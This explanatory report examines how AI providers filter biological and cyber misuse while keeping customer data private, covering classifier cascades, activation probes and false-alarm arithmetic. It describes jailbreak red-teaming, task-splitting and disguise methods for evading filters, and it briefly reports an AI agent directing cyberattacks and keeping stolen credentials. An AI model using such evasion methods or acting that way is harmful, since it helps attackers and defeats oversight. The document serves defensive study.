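# Blocking biological and cyber misuse of AI models without exposing user content to the provider

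## What the filters guard against and what keeping content private can mean

Misuse filters are automated checks that AI companies run alongside their models to stop people from getting help with serious harm, chiefly biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most are classifiers, smaller models that score a request or an answer and can block it or pass the request to a weaker model. A classifier normally has to read the text it scores and runs on machines that the AI company controls, but the company has usually promised its business customers to keep their content private. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that people too often frame preventing misuse and protecting privacy as a trade-off, and that encryption and specialised hardware can serve both. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of building such a system.

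In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. *OpenAI is launching a specialized AI model for drug discovery* (Tolomia, 2026) names Amgen and Moderna among the customers using it. Suppose a company like these is developing a vaccine and sends the model unpublished sequence data, failed laboratory results, and a question about why its weakened strain of a virus grows poorly. The company wants nobody outside to see any of this. The provider (the company that runs the model) has a reason to look, because someone who wanted the virus as a weapon might send a very similar question. OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind to organisations it had vetted, and Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported the launch alongside researchers' warnings that models trained on biological data could help someone design dangerous pathogens.

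### Why biology and cybersecurity get their own filters

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own capability assessments, its Claude Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor biological capabilities they could not find elsewhere. In cybersecurity, harm has already occurred. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation, documented by Anthropic in September 2026, against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

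Misuse in these two fields is hard to detect as well as severe, because dangerous requests often look like ordinary professional work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came out of work in which, as Anthropic recounts, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that crash blood pressure in humans. In cybersecurity, penetration testers attack systems at the owners' request, using the same commands a criminal would use.

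Providers have so far dealt with the ambiguity through fairly crude rules. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. After it narrowed the filter in August 2026, it still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so the vaccine company above would not get the model it wanted. For security work, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that this later model may find software vulnerabilities but may not write exploits for them. Penetration testing also goes to a weaker model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give vetted professionals looser filters. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Because the text of a request cannot resolve the ambiguity, these programmes rely on the customer's identity, which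 means the customer has to tell the provider more about itself.

Filters are only one layer of defence. Developers can also remove dangerous material from training data, train the model to refuse, or control who gets access, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The Forum warns that filters may block legitimate science, and that a user can get around them by splitting a malicious task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Cross-request monitoring, which looks for misuse across many requests, sessions or accounts, could detect such splitting, but the Forum says it is challenging to do this accurately without violating users' privacy or flagging harmless research.

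### The path of a request

Three parties appear along the path. The user writes the request. The customer is the organisation through which the user reaches the model, and it may have thousands of users. The provider runs the model. In the ordinary arrangement, with no special privacy technology, a request goes through these steps:

1. The customer's software sends the user's request to the provider. The customer can read and log it before it leaves. Encryption protects it on the way, and OpenAI, for one, encrypts business data both in transit and on its disks. The protection in transit ends at the provider's side, where the servers must decrypt the text before they can work on it.
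2. An input classifier scores the request. The text now lies unencrypted in the memory of a machine that the provider operates, and someone with enough control over that machine could read it. If the score is high, the provider blocks or reroutes the request. It also gains a flag, a short result such as a category of misuse and a severity.
3. The main model processes the request. The content is again in readable memory, and the provider may hold some of it in a cache so that the model need not process the same text twice. Certain filters work at this step, on the model's internal signals instead of on the text. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, call them intra-processing guardrails.
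4. An output classifier scores the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. An exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together, so it sees the most.
5. The answer travels back, encrypted again, to the customer and the user. The customer can log it.
6. Some of the content may stay behind. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* lists temporary logs, monitoring for abuse, debugging and longer-term storage as places where it can persist. Staff review usually belongs to this step, since a reviewer needs a record to open, and so does most cross-request monitoring.

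Users could therefore lose confidentiality at nearly every step, but in different ways. Software reads the content at steps 2 to 4, while storage and human review happen mainly at step 6. A privacy promise that covers one of these three may leave the other two unchanged.

A filter can err by missing harm or by flagging harmless work. Three rates measure this:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful exchanges that the filter catches.
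- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are truly harmful.

Because harmful requests are rare, a filter can have very low precision even when its recall and false-positive rate look good. In an invented example, a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate screens a million exchanges, ten of them harmful. It catches nine of the ten but also flags about a thousand harmless exchanges, so its precision is below 1%. Someone then has to review the flagged exchanges to find the nine harmful ones, and the privacy promise determines who may do that.

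### Five promises that people confuse

Providers and journalists use "private" for at least five different commitments.

| Promise | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No human reader | Provider staff opening prompts or answers | Software still reads the content, and the provider may store it |
| No storage | The provider keeping prompts or answers once it has processed the request | Software reads the content during processing, and the customer may keep a copy |
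| No provider key | The provider's staff decrypting stored content by themselves | Software with permission to use the key can decrypt and scan it |
| No reading during processing | The provider seeing content while the model and the filter work on it | The filter can still send the provider a flag |
| No knowledge of the decision | The provider learning whether the filter let the exchange through | The user still sees an answer or a refusal |

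The promise that no human will read the content is the weakest of the five, and it often has conditions. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read stored conversations by default. When an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI makes a stricter promise for its new monitoring system, Private Safety Processing. Under its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), staff get no access even to flagged content. In both cases, software reads everything. According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the systems analyse the content, discard it, and retain only narrow signals about any abuse.

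Under zero data retention (ZDR), the industry's term for no storage, the provider does not store prompts and answers once it has processed a request. The provider still analyses the content before discarding it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains, so a ZDR customer's request still passes through the classifiers. OpenAI makes one exception to ZDR. It keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. Ordinary subscribers were never promised ZDR, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out.

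ZDR does protect customers from outsiders who seek the records later. When a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, OpenAI replied that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data, as the deeplearning.ai article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts. A promise that no employee will read the logs would not have protected customers from that order.

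The term "zero data retention" (ZDR) has become looser during 2026. Help Net Security describes Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as monitoring that maintains ZDR, even though the customer keeps the content under that scheme. ZDR here refers only to what the provider stores.

When a provider stores content, encryption keys controlled by the customer can prevent the provider's staff from opening it. OpenAI is developing an option that does this for content on its own infrastructure. This differs from the routine disk encryption at step 1, which the provider can normally decrypt. Customer-managed keys do not stop software from reading the content, however. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, makes occasional 15-minute scans of records for which the customer holds the keys.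 As the deeplearning.ai article explains, software has to decrypt and read data to scan it, wherever the data is.

Hiding content during processing is a much bigger technical step because it covers steps 2 to 4 of the path, which the other promises don't cover. OpenAI began a closed alpha test of such a system, Private Inference, in November 2026. The computation runs in an isolated hardware environment, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

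Hardly any commercial provider has a motive to offer the last promise in the table, because a provider that never learns of an alert can't act on it. OpenAI, for example, receives the category and severity of an alert and uses them to decide whether to act against an account. In research, Min and colleagues have built a filter that keeps this promise. Its decision stays encrypted, so the server's operator can't tell whether the server returned the model's answer or a refusal.

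The five cannot be ranked so that each includes the ones before it. A provider can delete all content immediately and still read it while processing it. Sealed hardware can hide a prompt from the provider but still report that the prompt looked like an attempt to make a weapon. The one dependency is that hiding the filter's decision achieves little if the provider can read the prompt, because the provider could run the filter again.

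A promise not to train models on customer data limits one use of the content but doesn't restrict who reads it, who stores it, or how long they keep it, so it is not one of the five.

### Who distrusts whom

Customers distrust the provider, though less because they expect spying than because of their own obligations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what more than 100 companies told Anthropic. Adding another trusted data vendor meant notifying their own clients and changing contracts. Many also have to follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, which their own staff are already cleared to see. They accepted that someone should review suspicious activity, but wanted their own staff to do it. They also distrust their users a little. Companies have long monitored employees for insider risk, and now want to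 do the same for AI agents acting on their behalf.

The provider distrusts users because they may disguise a weapons project as research. It also has reason to be cautious about well-intentioned customers, because an attacker who steals credentials from a customer, such as a bank, can send requests under that customer's name. If the provider stops reviewing flags itself, it must also trust the customer to follow up on them.

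Users, such as a customer's employees or clients, are in the weakest position and get the least attention in these schemes. They may distrust both the provider and the customer, but most of the promises in the table are from the provider to the customer. Moving records from the provider to an employer satisfies the employer, but it may not satisfy an employee who asked the model something personal.

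Cryptographers reduce this to two parties. Min and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can, and a client that may send any malicious prompt and may try to recover an answer the filter has suppressed. This defines an attack clearly, but it treats the customer and the user as one party, so it cannot represent an honest company with a dishonest employee.

### Four ways of arranging the filter

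The provider can keep content for a limited time and search it for patterns. Anthropic began requiring this for its most capable models in June 2026, with a 30-day retention period. Alternatively, the customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys, and the provider's software can scan them there. The filter can also run in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the computer's operator should not be able to read. A fourth option is to run the filter on encrypted data using homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on text without decrypting it.

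## How biological and cyber filters work

All four arrangements have to run the same kind of filter. The filter's design determines how much text it must read, how long it needs that text and how much computing it uses. Encryption can multiply the computing needed for every operation. Anthropic has described its filters in unusual detail, and understanding them makes OpenAI's and Google's easier to follow.

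### The 2025 design

The current filters descend from a system that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes. It starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content the filter should allow and the kinds it should block. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, and forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic turned the rules into a working filter in four steps:

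1. Claude wrote a large number of prompts and answers for every class of content, allowed and forbidden.
2. Anthropic varied this material. It translated some of it into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
3. It added a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor, so that the filter would learn to leave such queries alone.
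4. It trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the result.

No customer's conversation appears anywhere in this recipe. When the rules change, the company can generate new examples and train again.

The output classifier's task was harder because users read an answer while the model is still writing it. The classifier therefore scored the unfinished answer repeatedly and cut it off once the score passed a threshold.

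The two classifiers together increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. This improved on a prototype that used even more computing and refused too many harmless requests, but it was still a lot to add to every request when almost all requests are harmless. Anthropic has since replaced this design.

### Reading the request and the answer together

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), replaced the separate classifiers with one exchange classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, because an answer often has no clear meaning without its question. An instruction to dilute something, warm it and stir for an hour could belong to a soup recipe, a school experiment or a method for making poison. The classifier needs the request to distinguish these cases, but the request alone doesn't show what the model went on to provide.

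The exchange classifier first scores the request alone. As the model writes, the classifier reads the answer in batches of tokens (words or pieces of words), each time with the whole conversation as context. Reprocessing all of it for each batch would take a lot of compute, so the classifier caches its work on the earlier text and processes only the new tokens. Cunningham and colleagues used their ordinary input classifier, without special training, and gave it both the request and the answer.

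In attack tests, replacing the output classifier with the exchange classifier more than halved the rate of serious breaches. It also increased the computation the filter needs by half, because a model the size of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, replaced an even smaller one for reading the answers. The change also affects privacy, because the exchange classifier needs the full conversation in readable memory until the answer ends, whereas the output classifier needed only the answer.

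### The cascade and its cost

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues use a small classifier to score every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. Because a flag from the first classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the first can raise many false alarms without any user noticing.

The first classifier, which uses less compute than the second, limits what the whole cascade can catch, because an exchange it lets through never reaches the second. Its threshold was therefore set low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in internal test data.

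The cost of a cascade is

cost of the cheap classifier + (share of traffic passed on × cost of the expensive classifier).

In a hypothetical system, a first classifier uses 1% as much compute as the main model and passes 5% of traffic to a second classifier, which uses 50% as much as the main model. The total is 1% + (5% × 50%) = 3.5% of the main model's compute, compared with 50% if the second classifier checked everything. If the first classifier passed on 10% of traffic, the total would rise to 6%. When the first classifier uses very little compute, nearly all of the total depends on how much traffic it passes on.

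The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built still used a lot of compute in its first stage. The first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for more than three quarters of that. With newer models and other engineering improvements, the cascade still used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Any large further reduction had to come from the first stage.

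### How a probe turns activations into a score

A probe replaced the low-compute classifier. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which encode what the model has computed about the text so far. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* points out that the model normally uses its activations once and discards them, so a probe gets its information with almost no extra computation.

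The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts z into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A z of 0 gives 50%, a z of 3 gives about 95% and a z of −3 gives about 5%.

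Cunningham and colleagues use activations from every layer as the probe's input because they found that it does worse with fewer layers. The probe still needs very little computation. In their example, a model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, and the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

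The score at a single token is unreliable, though, because the name of a pathogen may push z up sharply even in a history essay. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average z over the latest 16 tokens while training the probe. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one alarming word scores 6 and the fifteen tokens around it score −2 each. The word alone would give a probability above 99%, but the average is −1.5, which gives 18%. If twelve of the sixteen tokens score 3 and the other four score −2, the average is 1.75 and the probability is 85%. Cunningham and colleagues tried other lengths and found 16 about right. Without averaging, isolated spikes were not smoothed out, and very long windows also made the probe worse.

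In live use, a running average replaces this one. It mixes each new score with the previous average in fixed proportions, so the computer has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last sixteen scores.

The probe must score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph about fermentation, and then one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared paragraph, because one copy is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position in the text by the exponential of its averaged score, so a position that scores 3 counts about 150 times as much as one that scores −2. The harmless opening then has almost no influence on training compared with the suspicious stretch. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange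 also gets a heavy weight, which suits a filter where one flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

### The finished system

The version that Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade runs the probe on every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. For example, the probe flags harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers do.

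Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where a filter scores requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second automated check, which users didn't know about. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges would have been refused.

The cost formula accounts for the saving quite well. If the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total falls from 0.43 to 0.055, about an eighth. Cunningham and colleagues also report an eightfold reduction. They report that the finished system uses 3.5% as much compute as the 2025-style filter. This figure matches the result of the illustrative example above only by coincidence, since the example measured compute relative to the main model. Anthropic puts the overhead relative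 to the main model at about 1%.

### OpenAI's and Google's filters

Starting with its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, and it kept them for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that covers all conversations. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained for the purpose, identifies the answer's threat category, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also monitor the model as it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block the answer.

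Anthropic's first stage is a probe that checks for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's is a fast classifier that checks for a topic. Nearly everything the vaccine company from the previous section sends is about biology, so OpenAI's classifier would pass nearly all of it to the safety reasoner, and the cascade would save hardly any computing for that customer.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's research on probes against cyber misuse. The findings have informed the probes Google now runs on the public versions of Gemini. The probes in the study score only the user's input, using activations from one middle layer. Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's. The probe alone lets through prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high scores, and a language model decides only the cases in between. A probe combined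 with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and averaging over a prompt that long would obscure a short harmful passage. Training on such long prompts raised costs 22-fold. Kramár and colleagues instead designed a probe that can be trained on short prompts and still works on long ones. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, and its score is the highest of these averages.

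That solution can cause false alarms, according to He, Sel and colleagues (2026) in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a study with several co-authors from Anthropic. They argue that when the highest-scoring stretch of text decides the outcome, as it does in Google's probe and largely in Anthropic's, a few technical terms can get a harmless conversation flagged. This problem persisted even though Anthropic's training data already contained plenty of harmless science. Their probe averages the eight most suspicious windows of text, so several parts of the text have to support the verdict. During training they also penalise uneven scores in harmless exchanges, but not in harmful ones, where the evidence may be scattered, for instance between an opening request and a later elaboration.

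Their probe caught considerably more harmful exchanges than earlier probes did at the same false-positive rate. They ran these tests on openly available models of modest size, and the harmful exchanges about biology and chemistry were long, averaging around 3,000 tokens. On a more general set of much shorter texts, the advantage over Anthropic's method nearly disappeared. Requiring agreement between several passages makes sense when a conversation is long enough to contain several. It is less clear that this would help detect a single short passage in a huge prompt, the case that worried Kramár and colleagues.

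Google has said less about how its filters work for harms other than cyber misuse. Google (2026) describes safety filters outside the model as an additional layer of protection, and Kramár and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to other kinds of misuse.

### Different rules for biology and cybersecurity

The filters work in largely the same way in both fields, but the rules differ. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI restricts help that would make risky laboratory work easier. Its examples are troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. If the vaccine company's virus is respiratory, its question about the poorly growing strain is very close to the first example. In cybersecurity, the restrictions depend more on the scale of the work and how far it goes. Users outside OpenAI's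 trusted access programme cannot have agents search for vulnerabilities at scale or develop exploits that chain several flaws together.

Astra gives vetted defenders far more help with proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real and help defenders decide what to repair first. It completed 2.4% of the test tasks that asked for such an exploit under the standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for vetted defenders. These users are still monitored, and the highest-risk kinds of help remain blocked.

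Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes two layers of classifiers. The older set, which all of Anthropic's recent frontier models carry, blocks harmful chemical and biological use. The newer set detects the topics of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and triggers a switch to a weaker model, in this case Claude Opus 4.8. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the biology safeguards unchanged but loosened the limits on searching for vulnerabilities. It chose a wider safety margin for the rest of cybersecurity because the model had become more capable there, and accepted that the filter would block some harmless work.

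Since no classifier can cleanly separate attacks from defensive work, Kramár and colleagues decide in advance which errors matter most. When they set the probe's threshold, they give a weight of 50 to the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions. They do this because attacks are very rare and almost all users are doing something else entirely. As a result, the filter protects a programmer from false alarms much more carefully than it protects a security student.

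OpenAI's assumptions about attackers also differ between the two fields. In biology, it worries less about a single harmful answer getting through because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need tailored help many times. In cybersecurity, it assesses whole operations because attackers can split them into individually permissible steps.

### Which parts need stored content

A filter needs the content of an exchange only until scoring is finished. The probe uses each set of activations once and carries forward a running score. The exchange classifier needs the conversation until the answer ends, and a second-stage classifier or safety reasoner needs it until reaching a verdict. The activations are no less private than the text, since they encode it, so hiding the text but leaving the activations readable would probably protect little.

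OpenAI already runs one system of this kind under zero data retention. It checks whether Astra, working as an agent, is exceeding its user's instructions, and it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that its privacy commitments sometimes prevent it from explaining in detail why the system intervened.

Companies have used varying amounts of stored text to build the filters. Anthropic's 2025 method used synthetic examples and a contractor's queries. Cunningham and colleagues continued to use synthetic data, and their test attacks came from participants in a paid programme with explicit terms about data storage. Kramár and colleagues took random chat and coding requests from Google's products, removed personal information, and used them as examples of harmless use. A model can write dangerous-looking requests from a list of rules, but the variety of what ordinary people type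 is harder to invent, which may be why Google used real conversations for the harmless examples.

Setting the thresholds also requires realistic text. Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, and adjusted several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of it. They then measured the flag rate on Anthropic's own traffic in a shadow deployment. A company can count flags without keeping any conversations, but it cannot tell from the count how many flags were correct.

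OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A company therefore needs labelled text that it can run through each new model, and it must keep any user content in that text after the original request ends. A company that relies on synthetic text can keep it indefinitely without affecting any customer.

Investigation depends most directly on records. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may escalate it to deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. OpenAI also uses conversations from its investigations team to test its misuse monitors, along with synthetic examples and borderline cases from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic text and suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve them.

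## How often the filters err in biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic reports that its 2025 filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, or about one in 260. The company reports that the filter's 2026 successor flagged 0.05% of live traffic.

Anthropic calls this an 87% drop. The research paper also compares the finished system with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Against that version, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even less traffic than the finished system does.

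| Filter | Serious breaches found | Attack attempts | Breaches per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Finished system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The attackers looked for a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about such weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious breach if it produced answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and found one such method, which took 30 hours. It did not work on all eight questions, whereas four of the methods they found against the older design did.

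A single breach is weak evidence for a rate. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four breaches on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of one or none. The rounds also differed in the model under attack and the bounties offered. The result also depends on who is attacking. No paid participant found a universal jailbreak (one that works on all eight questions) for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

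These figures don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many attacks the participants could have thought of. The closest estimate comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, in which roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, because they could adapt to the filter, which recorded attacks can't do.

An attack that gets through may also yield less than the attacker hoped. Many jailbreaks scatter the request through other text and make the model answer in a disguised form, which makes the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on a test of graduate-level science, but only 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attacks' scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces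 accuracy even less.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

A flag rate of 0.05% sounds very low, but harmful requests are far rarer than that. Suppose a provider screens 10 million exchanges and one in a million is truly harmful. The filter has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Of the ten harmful exchanges it catches 9.5 on average. It also flags 0.05% of the other 9,999,990, which is about 5,000. Precision is therefore

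9.5 / (9.5 + 5,000) ≈ 0.2%,

or one correct flag in about 530. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, 500 times lower.

The share of harmful exchanges is an assumption here, and a provider can't measure it just by counting flagged exchanges, because the filter misses some attacks. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, the same filter would catch 950 of them and still raise 5,000 false alarms, so its precision would be 16%. Any precision figure a provider quotes therefore depends partly on how many of its users' exchanges are harmful.

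The provider can change the balance by moving the filter's threshold. In the table below, the middle row repeats the example above, and the other two rows are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Caught, of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.005% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 9.9 | 50,000 | 0.02% |

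Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 3,000 false alarms for each additional attack caught, and lowering it from middle to low adds more than 110,000 for each. That many false alarms might still be acceptable if a single miss could contribute to an epidemic, but it is hard to justify for a request that would help someone break into one badly protected website.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company made this choice. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Three days after the launch in June 2026, the US government placed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained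 a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic's own tests had found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier blocks help that an attacker could get from them.

A better classifier can reduce one error without increasing the other as much. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. Switches to a weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. Anthropic reports that the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. But it gives no recall figure, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from a smaller margin.

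### BioSafe-Guard and the balanced test

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) present BioSafe-Guard, a small input classifier that blocks requests to design toxic proteins. In each of five rounds, they trained it on four fifths of a set of 300 toxin-design prompts and 300 harmless protein-design prompts, then tested it on the rest. Its F1 score averaged 0.992 out of 1. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). BioSafe-Guard blocked 98.9% of 631 toxin prompts it had not seen in training, and wrongly blocked 1.0% of a separate test set of 300 harmless protein prompts.

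The F1 score is so high because half of the test prompts were harmful. With a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 1.0%, precision on a balanced set is about 99%. At the same rates, the filter would raise 9.9 correct flags and 100,000 false ones across the 10 million exchanges above. Precision would fall to 0.01% and F1 to about 0.0002.

This calculation is somewhat unfair to BioSafe-Guard, because most live traffic has nothing to do with proteins and should be easier to let through. But a test of 300 harmless prompts is too small to tell. A filter with a true false-positive rate of 1% would raise no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

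A filter that rarely blocks harmless prompts in a narrow test can still block many ordinary questions. In the same study, Quan and colleagues trained a second classifier, a general-purpose language model, on the same 600 prompts. It blocked 97.5% of the toxin prompts and only 0.7% of the harmless protein prompts, slightly better on the harmless ones than BioSafe-Guard. But when it filtered a biology exam given to Gemini 3 Flash, the model's score fell from 94.0% to 55.5% because the filter blocked ordinary biology questions. With BioSafe-Guard, which starts from a model trained on biomedical papers, the score fell by less than one point.

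Real attackers also try to look harmless. When Quan and colleagues rewrote the toxin requests to resemble legitimate research, BioSafe-Guard's detection rate fell to 92.0%, so it missed about seven times as many requests as before. It detected more when the attacker spread a request over several messages, reaching 97.8% by the third message.

### Figures for the current models

For its current models, Anthropic mostly publishes changes in the number of blocks. After the 85% cut in biology blocks in August, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 40% fewer than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% with Fable 5.1 and by about 60% again with Fable 5.2. Anthropic took these measurements on different mixes of products, so they are only roughly comparable.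 If they were fully comparable, 100 blocks in each field on the original Fable 5 would have fallen to about 9 in biology and 16 in cybersecurity.

Not every block that disappeared was a corrected error, because part of the first 60% came from the looser rule on searching for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers "fully saturate" its test of recall, meaning that they flag essentially all of the harmful examples and the test can no longer distinguish a good filter from a better one. To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5. Because a model assigned the labels, a false alarm in this test only shows that two automated systems classified a session differently.

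Quan and colleagues provide an outside comparison of different companies' models in biology, though newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused all 631 toxin-design prompts, GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 22.2%. The older GPT-5 refused 97.5%, but on 50 prompts reworded with synonyms, 52% of its answers contained a protein sequence that screening software classified as both plausible and toxic. Nobody made these proteins in a laboratory. A refusal rate of 100% is also limited as evidence, since a filter that blocked all of biology would achieve it too.

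In cybersecurity, the published results for the other two companies measure different things. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much exploit writing the standard safeguards block, but not how many of the blocked users are defenders. Kramár and colleagues compared designs for Gemini's cyber probes on test data.

### Why cybersecurity is harder to separate

In biology, much of the harmless traffic has little to do with weapons work. Patients ask about blood tests, and students ask about cell division. The 85% came from Anthropic describing such uses in its rules and letting them through. Professional biologists gained much less because the filter still applied to their research.

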